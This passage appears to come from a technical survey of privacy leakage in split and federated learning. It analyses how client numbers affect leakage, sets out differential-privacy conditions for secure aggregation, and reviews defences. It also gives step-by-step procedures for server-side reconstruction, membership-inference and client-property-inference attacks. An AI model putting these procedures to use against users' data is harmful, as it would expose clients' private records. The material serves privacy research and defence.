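The leakage about Ana has two parts. The first is what her own upload leaks, which doesn't depend on the number of clients, n. The second is what the other uploads add. It is zero if the clients' data are independent, and positive if, say, Ana's brother takes part and has the same inherited condition. As long as the layers that compute the features stay the same, adding a client therefore can't reduce the leakage about Ana.

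More clients can also make attacks easier. SDAR, the passive attack in which the server trains a substitute for the client's layers, works better when the server has more features to imitate, and each new client sends more. In plain split learning, clients pass their layers to one another, so a single client who colludes with the server can give it an exact copy of them. If each client independently has a 1% chance of colluding, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 100 clients and 99% with 500.

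UnSplit reconstructs a client's inputs while guessing the client's parameters. Shabbir and colleagues write that if many clients take turns and all update the same parameters, the arrangement "functionally mirrors a single-client configuration with aggregated data". They argue this from the design of the protocol, and the tests of UnSplit they review used one client. They also describe an attack that trains an imitation of the client's layers. A server can apply this attack to many clients without changing it.

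Some attacks require several clients. In one that Shabbir and colleagues review, a curious client trains its own copy of the server's layers from the server's responses. It then uses the copy to generate samples of classes it doesn't hold.

### An experiment with six clients

The number of clients can still affect leakage indirectly, because the clients' layers learn from everyone's data. A result in *Server-Side Local Gradient Averaging and Learning Rate Acceleration for Scalable Split Learning* (Pal, Uniyal and colleagues, 2021) seems to show this effect. In the paper's method, clients send features and labels to the server in parallel. The server averages the gradients of some clients, called active clients, and sends each of them that average instead of the usual separate gradient.

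Pal and colleagues trained a network with nine layers on each client and seven on the server, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They then fed the features from one randomly chosen client to a decoder and measured the loss between the decoder's reconstruction and the original picture. A higher loss means a worse reconstruction.

| Share of the six clients that were active | Reconstruction loss |
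|---|---|
| None | 0.2153 |
| 25% | 0.2142 |
| 50% | 0.2166 |
| 75% | 0.2296 |
| 100% | 0.2759 |

The loss is 28% higher when all six clients are active than when none are. But in every row, the server receives each client's features separately and can link them to that client. The averaging changes only the gradients that train the clients' layers, so any protection has to come from those layers producing different features.

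One possible reason is that the layers learn less well. An averaged gradient combines corrections for several clients' pictures, so it may not suit the pictures of each client that applies it. With 20 clients, averaging everyone's gradients cut accuracy from 86% to 61%. Averaging three quarters of them preserved accuracy, but in the six-client test this setting raised the reconstruction loss by only 7%.

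The differences between the first three rows are too small to mean much. When a quarter of six clients are active, rounding leaves one client, and the average is just that client's gradient, so the first two rows should differ only by chance. They differ by 0.0011, and the third row is only 0.0013 above the first. Pal and colleagues present the loss as a proxy for mutual information, but it also depends on the decoder, which came from a network pre-trained on CIFAR-10. A decoder trained on features from these clients might do better.

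Most importantly, the experiment tests how a server should train six clients. The number of clients never varied, so the results cannot show whether a larger number, such as sixty, would be safer.

### More participants in vertical federated learning

When clients hold different attributes of the same people, a new participant can add to what the label holder knows about each person. Suppose that each participant's upload reflects a person's income, plus independent noise as variable as income itself. If both are normally distributed, n uploads together leak

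½ log₂(1 + n) bits

about the income. That is 0.5 bits with one participant, 1 bit with three and 1.7 bits with ten. The label holder averages away the noise, as anyone would with repeated measurements.

Few experiments seem to vary the number of participants. The two described earlier, with up to four and up to 16 participants, concern labels and split a fixed set of attributes among the participants. Neither shows how well a label holder can reconstruct a person's attributes when added participants bring new attributes.

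### What a low average promises

When the server sees only the sum of the clients' uploads, average leakage falls as clients join. But a low average can still include rare leaks of whole pictures, as it can for labels. At the estimated 1,403 bits per CIFAR-10 picture, a system that fully reveals one picture in a thousand and nothing about the rest leaks a mean of 1.4 bits per picture. The mean is the same for a system that reveals 1.4 bits about every picture, which may expose nobody's picture in recognisable form.

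Pinsker's inequality shows what a low average does guarantee. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let I be the leakage in nats. Compare the distribution of what the observer sees when Ana's data have a particular value with its distribution over all possible values. Averaged over her possible data, the distance between the two is at most

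√(I/2).

A leakage of 0.01 bits is 0.0069 nats, so the average distance is at most 0.06. Whatever attack the observer runs, Ana's actual data changes the chance of any given result, such as "this client is ill", by at most six percentage points on average. An observer trying to learn a yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false will be right at most 56% of the time.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare facts. A disease that affects one person in 1,200 has an entropy of only 0.0097 bits. An upload could therefore reveal with certainty whether Ana has it while leaking less than 0.01 bits. The distance is almost 1 for the few people who are ill, but they barely affect the average.

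Pinsker's inequality also gives no useful bound once the leakage reaches 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, because the distance it bounds can never exceed 1. The earlier sum, with r = 10,000 effective dimensions and n = 1,000 clients, leaks about 7.2 bits per round, which is well above this threshold. Reducing the leakage to 0.01 bits would take about 720,000 clients. Since the bound is proportional to the square root of the leakage, halving it takes four times as many clients.

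### One client alone in some coordinates

A sum protects Ana only in the coordinates where other clients' values vary. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with four clients whose updates differ in one respect: the last quarter of the values is zero for the first three clients and non-zero for the fourth. With updates of four numbers each, it might look like this:

| Client | Update |
|---|---|
| Ben | 2, 5, 1, 0 |
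| Cem | 3, 1, 4, 0 |
| Dora | 1, 2, 2, 0 |
| Ana | 4, 0, 3, 7 |
| Sum | 10, 8, 10, 7 |

The last number in the sum is Ana's own. If she changes one training record and her 7 becomes an 8, the server sees the exact change. Adding a thousand clients with a zero in that position would not hide it. Similarly, in the text models mentioned at the start, a word's gradients are non-zero only if somebody typed it. If Ana is the only person to use a word, the sum contains her gradients for that word unchanged.

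This doesn't contradict the bound on average leakage, which assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, cases like Ana's can occur but may be rare enough to have little effect on the average. This one case does rule out differential privacy, which allows no such exception beyond the small probability δ.

### When is a sum private without added noise?

Zhang and colleagues give two general conditions for a sum to provide differential privacy using only the randomness in the other clients' updates:

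1. That randomness must be independent of the client's own update.
2. Every update the client might send must lie within the range of values that the other clients' updates can produce together.

The second condition fails in the example, because the others can produce only zeros in the last position.

They make this precise for training in which each client averages the gradients of b randomly chosen samples out of its k. Every possible sum is then a weighted combination of individual samples' gradients. Suppose Ana replaces one record with another whose gradient is not a weighted combination of the existing ones. Whenever her batch includes the new record, the sum is one that was impossible before, so the server can tell that something changed. No finite ε can then hold unless δ is at least b/k, the chance that the batch includes the record. With b = 32 and k = 1,000, that is 3.2%, far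 too high for a useful guarantee.

Large models have many directions that the other clients' gradients don't span. In the experiments with 50 clients and about 1,000 pictures each, the largest network had 82,554 parameters. The gradients of 50,000 pictures can span at most 50,000 directions, which leaves more than 32,000 in which a new picture's gradient could point. Adding clients would eventually cover these too, but only if their gradients point in new directions.

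Ordinary training fails to provide differential privacy even when every direction is covered. Each client has a finite number of samples, so it can form only a finite number of batches, and the sum can take only a finite set of values. Changing a record generally produces values outside that set, so an observer who knew all the other records could in principle detect the change by checking the sum. Differential privacy protects against an observer who knows this much, so its failure doesn't mean that a real server could carry out the check.

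The sum can provide differential privacy if clients weight their samples differently. Instead of picking a batch, each client multiplies every sample's gradient by its own normally distributed random weight. The sum is then normally distributed too. Suppose that no sample's gradient is longer than G, and let L be the sum over all clients of the smallest variance that each client's gradients have in any direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that one round satisfies differential privacy with

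ε = [2αbG²/k² + αG²/((α − 1)k)] / (L − αG²/k) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1),

where α can be any number between 1 and kL/G², and b now sets the size of the random weights.

Adding clients increases L, which reduces ε. An ideal case has k = 1,000, b = 32, δ = 0.00001 and a tiny model of 100 parameters, whose gradients vary as much as possible and equally in every direction. With the best choice of α, ε falls from 0.31 for 10 clients to 0.067 for 100 and 0.018 for 1,000, all of which are strong guarantees.

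These conditions are very hard to meet. The smallest variance is above zero only if a client's own gradients cover every direction, so each client needs at least as many samples as the model has parameters. For a client with 1,000 pictures and a network of 82,554 parameters, the variance is zero in at least 81,554 directions. The random weights are also, in effect, added noise. With k = 1,000 and b = 32, their standard deviation is 5.6 times their mean, and about 43% of them are negative.

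A second version of the theorem requires variance only within a smaller set of directions, provided that every client's gradients stay inside it. This is more realistic, because the gradients of large networks tend to settle into a small subspace during training. But a single unusual record could violate the condition, so this tendency is not enough for a worst-case guarantee. Checking the condition would also require inspecting individual gradients, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clients need to add noise in practice.

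A small effective dimension r therefore lowers the bound on average leakage but weakens the worst-case guarantee, because it leaves more directions in which a single unusual client would stand alone.

### Telling two updates apart

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which can itself be sensitive information. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical record used to train a model for predicting cancer. Anyone who learns that the record was included may infer that the patient has cancer.

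Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested a related question. Suppose the server knows that Ana sent one of two possible updates. Can it tell which one from the sum of everyone's updates in a single round? Their attack treats the other clients' updates as noise:

1. Simulate a client's training 25,000 times on similar data, to learn the average update and how updates vary.
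2. Generate a few thousand more possible updates, and choose the two that are easiest to tell apart.
3. Given the real sum, calculate which of the two is more likely to be part of it.

Ngo and colleagues ran this test in the first round of training, with 60, 70 or 90 clients taking part. One model had 210 parameters and was trained on Adult, a set of about 30,000 census records. The other had 7,850 parameters and was trained on 280,000 pictures of handwritten digits. They ran 5,000 trials for each starting model.

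On the census records, the server could keep its rates of wrongly rejecting the first update and wrongly rejecting the second down to 0.5% at the same time. On the digits, both rates were lower still. Going from 60 to 90 clients made little difference. In terms of differential privacy, δ was still above 0.1 at ε = 7, even though an ε of 7 already allows one update to make a result about 1,100 times as likely as the other does. The true values may be worse, because 5,000 trials are too few to demonstrate an ε much above 7.2.

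The number of parameters explains why so many clients hide so little. With enough clients, the sum of the others' updates is roughly normally distributed. Let Δ be the distance between the two candidate updates, measured in standard deviations of that sum. If the server makes both errors equally often, each has probability Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The error is 31% for Δ = 1 and 0.5% for Δ = 5.2. For updates with d parameters and a limited length, Ngo and colleagues show that the two most different updates are at least

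Δ = 2√(d/n)

apart, where n is the number of other clients. Each parameter gives the server a little more evidence, and the evidence adds up. To bring Δ down to 1, there must be at least four other clients for every parameter. That is 31,400 clients for the digit model and about 330,000 for the network with 82,554 parameters. Splitting the model into small pieces and summing each piece separately doesn't help, because the server can combine the evidence from all of them.

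These results are compatible with low average leakage. For 90 clients, the normal formula gives 0.008 bits per dimension, or up to 1.7 bits for all 210 parameters. Choosing correctly between two equally likely updates 99.5% of the time takes just under one bit.

The test is easier for the server than ordinary membership inference. The two candidates are complete updates, chosen from thousands because they are very different, and they may come from entirely different records. Two updates that differ in one record out of several hundred would usually be much closer together. The experiment therefore shows that a sum of 90 updates gives no useful worst-case guarantee for a client's update, but it doesn't measure how often a server could detect one person's record.

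The final result of training can also reveal whether a person's data was used, even if the server sees only sums. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a way to test this for institutions that jointly look for patterns in donors' immune cells. The attacker tries to reconstruct each donor's data from the shared patterns and measures the error, which tends to be smaller for donors whose data helped determine the patterns than for other people.

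### Sums over changing groups

As in the repeated salary survey, a server can learn about one client by comparing sums over different groups. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem hold the numbers 4, 7 and 4, and two of them take part in each round of training. The server receives a sum of 11 from Ana and Ben, 11 from Ben and Cem, and 8 from Ana and Cem. Adding the first and third sums and subtracting the second gives 8, which is twice Ana's number. The server needs no special access, since it normally chooses who takes part.

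In real training, a client's update changes from round to round, so the server cannot solve the equations exactly. It can use regression to estimate each client's average update instead, but the errors add up over thousands of parameters. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, avoid this problem by estimating a single number per client. To find out which clients hold a particular picture, the server proceeds as follows:

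1. In each round, use other, similar data to simulate updates with and without the picture.
2. Train a simple detector that gives each update a score, computed as a weighted sum of its values.
3. Apply the same weights to the real sum. Because the score is linear, the result is the total of the participants' scores.
4. Combine the totals from all rounds to estimate each client's score, giving more weight to rounds in which the detector works well.
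5. Find the set of clients that best explains these scores.

Kerkouche and colleagues tested the method with 50 clients, five of whom had the picture. Ten clients took part in each of 300 rounds. The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients who have the picture with the share of clients with the picture whom the server flags. The best F1 score was 86%, compared with 18% for flagging every client. The method needed about 100 rounds, twice the number of clients, to become reliable.

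The same approach can find clients who sabotage training, for example by adjusting their models to increase the loss. This helps an honest server, but it also confirms that sums reveal what individual clients are doing. Sabotage was easier to detect than a single picture because it affects the whole update.

Adding clients made the attack less accurate. The table shows the F1 scores of two simpler methods for detecting this kind of sabotage when each client had 25 CIFAR-10 images and five clients were saboteurs.

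| Clients | Estimating whole updates | Estimating one score per client |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 83% |
| 100 | 69% | 62% |
| 200 | 21% | 24% |

The full method, which also uses the detector's reliability in each round, lost less accuracy. Part of the decline may come from the test's design. The number of saboteurs stayed at five, so their share fell from 10% to 2.5%, which lowers the F1 score even if the detector is just as good. A detector that catches 90% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 2% of honest clients would have an F1 score of 87% with 50 clients and 67% with 200. More clients also mean more unknowns. At two rounds per client, 200 clients would need about 400 rounds, so the server might recover some of the lost accuracy with longer training.

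Kerkouche and colleagues found that all the membership inference methods became less accurate at detecting a picture as clients' datasets grew, because one picture has less influence on an update computed from many. Keeping the same group of clients in every round would also stop the server from separating their scores in this way, since it would get the same total each time. Choosing a new group each round saves bandwidth, but it also gives the server the different equations it needs to separate the scores.

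All the bounds for sums assume that the server follows the protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes attacks by a malicious server that work however many clients take part.

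## What else lowers leakage, and at what cost in accuracy?

When few clients take part, or the server has to read each upload separately, a client must protect its data by changing what it uploads. It can add noise, train its layers to pass on less of the input, or send fewer numbers. Some defences limit what any attack could achieve, while others have only resisted the attacks that researchers tried. A failed attack is better evidence for a defence if the attacker knew the defence and trained on protected uploads, because a real server often supplies the clients' software and so could do the same.

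### Noise on features or gradients

Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test the one-upload protocol and three methods that upload gradients. One gradient method trained a network from a random start, one retrained all the layers of a pre-trained network, and one retrained only its last layers. In all four, clients added Gaussian noise for differential privacy with δ = 10⁻⁶, and the researchers compared accuracy at several values of ε.

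| Samples per client, k | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 4 | Feature upload keeps good accuracy; every gradient method fails to converge |
| 100 | Retraining the last layers beats feature upload when ε is 4 or more |
| 600 | Every gradient method beats feature upload |

A client that shares gradients must add fresh noise in every round, and the amount needed for a given ε grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If it shares features instead, it adds noise only once, because the server trains on the same noisy features throughout. But a gradient averages over the client's k samples, so replacing one sample changes it by an amount proportional to 1/k. With 600 samples instead of 4, a client can add about 150 times less noise to its gradients for the same ε. A larger k doesn't reduce the noise that features need, because each set of features comes from a single sample.

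However, shuffled labels leak more when k is large. With 50,000 samples in total, a client's label batch leaks 0.04 bits at k = 4. At k = 600 there are only 83 clients, so the shuffled list leaves at most 6.4 bits of uncertainty about a batch that started with about 43. Wang and colleagues point out that studies of differential privacy usually assume a small number of clients with hundreds of samples each, the conditions that expose label batches.

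Designers can partly avoid this conflict. In the one-upload protocol, clients can shuffle their samples individually instead of in batches. In the gradient methods, the server has to infer the label counts from the gradients, and the noise makes its estimates less accurate. However, the noise hides the label of one sample much better than the overall mix of labels in 600 samples.

The ε values in this comparison are not strict guarantees. Wang and colleagues set the noise using the largest difference they found in the training data and the spread of each upload, so the noise level depends on private data. They also seem to measure that difference one number at a time, whereas the standard theorem uses the length of the whole vector of differences, which can be up to 64 times as large for 4096 features. A strict version would cap the length of every upload in advance and might need much more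 noise. The tests measured accuracy but not the success of attacks. The noise on the features also doesn't protect the labels sent with them.

If the server sees only a sum, each of n clients can add 1/n of the required noise variance. With 100 clients, each adds a tenth of the standard deviation it would need alone. Clients who collude with the server can subtract their own noise, so the honest clients' noise has to be enough on its own.

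No such sharing is possible for features in split federated learning. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested PixelDP, which adds noise to features, with a ResNet-18 network and CIFAR-100. The noise prevented effective reconstruction only when ε was as low as 0.1, which cut accuracy from 51% to 39%. PixelDP's guarantee covers only small changes to the pixels, because its designers wanted to stop attackers from fooling classifiers with slightly altered pictures. By contrast, a local guarantee for whole pictures with δ = 0 would limit an upload to 7.2 bits even at ε = 5, far too few for a recognisable picture.

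The paper proposes PM-SFL, which randomizes the client's layers instead of adding noise. The weights of these layers stay fixed, and training adjusts only the probability of keeping each weight. For every batch, the client draws a random mask that switches some weights off, then uploads the features that the remaining weights produce. After several batches, it draws a mask from its updated probabilities and sends it to the server, using one bit per weight. The server then averages the masks from all participating clients. With s clients in a round, the average has a squared error of at most 1/(4s) per weight, so more clients make training more precise.

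The paper reports that PM-SFL is more accurate and resists reconstruction better than the methods it is compared with, and it includes a differential privacy analysis. The protection depends on the masks staying unpredictable. A weight that the client keeps with probability 0.99 adds almost no randomness, and the server knows the averaged probabilities. The strongest attacker would therefore know both the fixed weights and the averaged probabilities.

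### Training features to carry less

A client can also train its layers to keep only what the task needs. Xia and colleagues do this by maximising the conditional entropy of the input given the features, which sets a floor on the reconstruction error. In their main test, the client runs the first two convolutional layers of VGG11, about a tenth of the computation. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the pictures through the client's layers and add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.025.
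2. Sort the noisy features into clusters, three for each class.
3. Add a penalty to the loss that grows with the spread of each cluster relative to the noise.

The penalty makes pictures in the same cluster harder to tell apart once the client has added noise. Xia and colleagues combined it with seven existing defences and attacked each combination with inverse networks. The attacker had the client's layers and the full training set, so the test covers an observer who knows the defence. The table shows results for new CIFAR-10 pictures.

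| Existing defence | Accuracy, without → with the penalty | Reconstruction error, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow layer with 8 channels | 90.9% → 90.7% | 0.0041 → 0.0058 |
| ResSFL | 89.7% → 90.1% | 0.0240 → 0.0251 |
| PATROL | 89.6% → 89.7% | 0.0293 → 0.0335 |
| Noise and adversarial training | 87.8% → 87.6% | 0.0336 → 0.0355 |
| Average of all seven | 88.9% → 88.9% | 0.0179 → 0.0200 |

With no defence, accuracy was 91.9% and the error was 0.0014, so the existing defences provide most of the protection and cause nearly all the loss of accuracy. The penalty raised the average error by 12%. If the error followed the entropy formula exactly, this would mean 0.08 bits less leakage per pixel value, or about 245 bits per picture. On the FaceScrub face dataset, the penalty raised the average error by 40%, but the existing defences had already cut accuracy from 87% to 81%.

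The lower bound on error holds for every attack, but the method can't determine its value. That would require the entropy of natural images, which nobody can calculate, so Xia and colleagues substitute a constant. Their estimate also assumes that the clusters are normally distributed. It can be used to tell which of two networks leaks less, but not to guarantee a minimum error.

*Reimagining Mutual Information for Defense against Data Leakage in Collaborative Inference* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents InfoScissors, which protects both inputs and predictions in a U-shaped arrangement. During training, one helper network learns to reconstruct the input from the client's features, and another learns to predict the label from the server's features. The main network is trained to make both helpers fail while still predicting accurately. The penalties come from CLUB, the upper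 bound on mutual information.

Duan and colleagues tested the InfoScissors defence on a ResNet-18 in which the client ran only the first convolutional layer and the last block. One attacker had a copy of the client's first layer and searched for pictures with matching features. InfoScissors kept the structural similarity of this attacker's reconstructions below 0.2, and lowered accuracy by less than 2% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. A second attacker, without that copy, trained an inverse network and did no better, but it had only 40 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 400 for CIFAR-100. Duan and colleagues report that the defence also worked when this attacker had more pictures.

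InfoScissors adds no noise, so it may make features hard to read without removing much information. The leakage is still the full entropy of the image unless the client's layer maps different images to the same features. A better attack might therefore succeed where the tested ones failed.

This problem is clearer when the server tries to predict labels. It trained a classifier on its own features with the same small sets of labelled pictures, and the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, which is chance, while the main network lost less than 0.5% accuracy. Even when the server tampered with training to make its features more revealing, Duan and colleagues could reduce the attack to chance while losing less than 1% accuracy. But the client's final layers predict the class from those features with roughly 76% accuracy or more, so by Fano's inequality the features contain at least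 about 1.7 bits about the label. A server with more labelled pictures could probably extract some of that information.

Duan and colleagues prove limits on how well any attack can do, but the limits include the gap between a trained approximation and the true distribution, which is unknown. The limit on label prediction also applies to the client's own final layers, which predict labels well, so it can't be close to chance.

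*InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2026) removes information before adding noise, so that it needs less noise. The client converts each picture into 64 frequencies, as JPEG compression does, and discards the lowest ones, which carry most of what people see. It trains its part of the model to bring the features of different pictures closer together, then adds enough noise to reach a target value of FSInfo, the Fisher-based leakage measure. The paper tests each part of the method on CIFAR-10, with one convolutional layer on the client and 54 of the 64 frequencies kept.

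| Version | Accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 73.3% | 0.0843 |
| Without removing frequencies | 62.7% | 0.0849 |
| Without bringing features together | 74.5% | 0.0835 |
| Without noise | 72.7% | 0.0826 |

Removing frequencies keeps accuracy more than ten points higher at almost the same error, because the client then needs much less noise. The remaining noise makes little difference to the attack, but discarding more frequencies has a larger effect. With 41 left, the error rises to 0.150 and accuracy falls to 69%, and with 32 left, accuracy falls to 36%. Pixels run from −1 to 1 in these tests, so an error of 0.0843 equals 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1.

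In the threat model, the attacker has similar pictures and a copy of the client's layers. Deng and colleagues say the noise provides a theoretical guarantee, but FSInfo covers only unbiased attackers. Discarding frequencies also makes the determinant in the FSInfo formula zero for the original pixels, so the target value can't hold exactly for them.

### Sending fewer numbers

*LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) compresses the features with a fixed random projection. The server draws a random matrix before training and sends it to all clients. Each client multiplies its 4096 features by the matrix to get 512, 256 or 128 numbers, and uploads those. The server expands them back to 4096, either with the same matrix or with a small trained network. The projection roughly preserves distances between pictures, so the server can still separate the classes. An optional penalty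 pulls features of the same class together.

The projection reduced accuracy by 3–6% of its original value on CIFAR-10, 5–14% on CIFAR-100, and less than 2% on Fashion-MNIST. Eightfold compression also reduced traffic from 153 GB to 19 GB with five clients and 100 passes over CIFAR-10.

The attacker knew the matrix and could undo the expansion. The table shows how well SDAR, the passive attack that trains a substitute for the client's layers, reconstructed CIFAR-10 pictures at eightfold compression.

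| Upload | Squared error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Full features | 0.0076 | 0.83 |
| Compression learned in training | 0.0185 | 0.68 |
| Random projection | 0.0163 | 0.52 |
| Random projection, weak class penalty | 0.0263 | 0.37 |
| Random projection, strong class penalty | 0.0191 | 0.53 |

The random projection roughly doubled the squared error, but ordinary learned compression did slightly better on this measure. Making the class penalty ten times stronger undid most of its benefit on both measures. The ranking of the defences therefore depends on the measure and on settings that a designer would have to tune.

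Results for another attack, UnSplit, are even harder to interpret because it produced completely black pictures against the projection, with exactly the same error for every compression level, penalty and random matrix. The attack had stopped working, so its error doesn't measure how much the uploads leak.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that LightSplit gives no formal privacy guarantee. Each upload contains 128 numbers of 32 bits, so it can reveal at most 4096 bits. But the client uploads each picture again in every pass, using layers that have changed since the last one. After six passes, the limit reaches 24,576 bits, the most that a CIFAR-10 picture can contain.

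Going from 10 to 100 clients barely changed LightSplit's accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, LightSplit lost about three points of accuracy, compared with five for the undefended network. These tests didn't measure leakage. The class penalty works best when clients share their layers. When each client had its own layers, a moderate penalty cut accuracy by 33% with the fixed expansion and by 70% with the trained one.

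### Prompts

Language models make this trade-off harder, because the server needs information about which words the prompt contains to continue it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues add a bottleneck after each of the four transformer layers that run on the client. Each bottleneck compresses a token's features into 256, 512 or 1024 numbers and then expands them. The result replaces the original features instead of being added to them, because a reversible adjustment would leave the mutual information unchanged. The client trains the bottleneck against a token classifier while preserving the model's ability to predict the next token.

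Perplexity measures the loss in accuracy. A perplexity of 90 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 90 equally likely ones. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with the narrowest bottleneck and equal weight on privacy and prediction. The attacker trained a new classifier on protected uploads.

| Text | Tokens recovered, before → after | Perplexity, before → after | Extra uncertainty per token |
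|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92.4% → 63.4% | 33.7 → 90.1 | 1.4 bits |
| Clinical notes | 88.7% → 53.7% | 25.9 → 60.1 | 1.2 bits |
| Legal cases | 96.7% → 53.8% | 7.8 → 11.9 | 0.6 bits |

The bottleneck is clearly useful for legal text, where Laplace noise left 85.8% of tokens recoverable and gave a worse perplexity of 17.4. On airline reviews, the same noise did about as well as the bottleneck, with 64.9% of tokens recovered and a perplexity of 75. The paper's comparison favours the bottleneck more strongly because it lists a recovery rate of about 51% for all three kinds of text. In the detailed results, those figures are for the attacker that trained alongside the defence, not the new attacker.

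It is also unclear how well the defence protects sensitive words. Noorbakhsh and colleagues report that, at the strongest setting, the attacker recovered 54% to 58% of uncommon tokens and 88% to 99% of common ones. The overall rate should therefore be between 54% and 99%, but in their main results it is between 26% and 45% for the same model and bottleneck size.

The paper describes one attacker as knowing the bottleneck's weights and training from scratch, but labels its results as those of the attacker that trained alongside the defence. The bottleneck's size alone guarantees little protection, because even at 16 bits each, 256 numbers can hold 4096 bits, while identifying a token takes only 15. On a small edge computer, the bottlenecks increased total response time by 6% to 8%.

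### Labels

In vertical federated learning, model completion works because training turns a client's layers into good predictors of the label. *VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses secret sharing to prevent the client from reading some of these layers. It splits each weight into random-looking numbers that add up to the weight, and gives each participant one of them. Together, the participants can compute the layer's output without any of them seeing the weight.

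Secret sharing slows training down, so the label holder hides only the layers that matter most:

1. Train a copy of the client's part of the network on a small auxiliary dataset.
2. Run the model completion attack on the copy.
3. If the attack is more accurate than a chosen limit, hide another layer, starting with those that have had the largest gradients.
4. Repeat the test after each pass through the data.

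In tests with five kinds of network and 13 datasets, VMask reduced the attack's accuracy to what an attacker would get with random weights. The networks' own accuracy fell by an average of at most 0.34%. For DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million parameters, accuracy fell by 0.09% and training took about 1.8 times as long. For an image network, VMask was up to 60,846 times faster than a method that trains on encrypted data.

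The label holder's limit applies to one attack, run on a copy, so it does not bound leakage. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that some leakage is inevitable, because a client with labelled samples can train a new model on its own data. Hiding layers also does not stop a client from clustering its raw data and using a returned gradient to label the clusters. LADSG addresses this weakness more directly by disguising the gradients, but its results also cover only particular attacks.

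Randomised labels do give a bound. Under label differential privacy, a client sends the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + c − 1) and otherwise picks one of the other c − 1 classes at random. For ten balanced classes, this gives:

| ε | Chance of sending the true label | Leakage from the label sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.11 bits |
| 2 | 45% | 0.59 bits |
| 4 | 86% | 2.29 bits |

The bound holds even if the observer knows the procedure. More clients help recover the lost accuracy because random errors average out. To estimate how common a class is as precisely as before, the server needs about 46 times as many labels at ε = 1 and 7 times as many at ε = 2. If the clients also shuffle their labels, leakage about each client falls further as n grows.

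But label differential privacy doesn't protect the features shared with the label, so the lower bound on label leakage from useful features still applies. A server that learns an accurate classifier from the noisy labels can use it to guess the true labels.

### Comparing the methods

The table summarizes these methods. "No" in the last column means that the server still reads or infers from each client's data separately, so adding clients doesn't hide it.

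| Method | What it protects | Kind of guarantee | Cost in accuracy | Do more clients help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on features, one upload | Features, not labels | Differential privacy, if the client caps its uploads | Low at k = 4, but gradient methods do better at k = 600 | They improve accuracy |
| Noise on gradients | Each sample and its label | Differential privacy, if the client caps its uploads | Fails at k = 4, best at k = 600 | Yes, if the server sees only the sum |
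| Probabilistic masking | Inputs | Differential privacy analysis that relies on random masks | Lower than for noise, as reported | They improve accuracy |
| Conditional entropy penalty | Inputs | Floor on error, of unknown height | 1 to 5 points, mostly from the defences it joins | No |
| InfoScissors | Inputs and predictions | Limits with unknown terms | Below 2% for inputs, below 1% for predictions | No |
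| InfoDecom | Inputs | Approximate, for unbiased attackers | Leaves 73% on CIFAR-10, ten points better than without removing frequencies | No |
| LightSplit | Inputs | None beyond the size of the upload | 3% to 6% on CIFAR-10, 5% to 14% on CIFAR-100 | No |
| Prompt bottleneck | Prompts | Only if all prompts are equally likely | 0.6 to 1.4 bits per token | No |
| VMask | Labels | None; resists model completion | At most 0.34% on average | No |
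| LADSG | Labels | None; weakens known attacks | Below 5% | No |
| Randomised labels | The label sent, not the features | Label differential privacy | Grows quickly as ε falls | Yes, for accuracy, and for leakage if shuffled |
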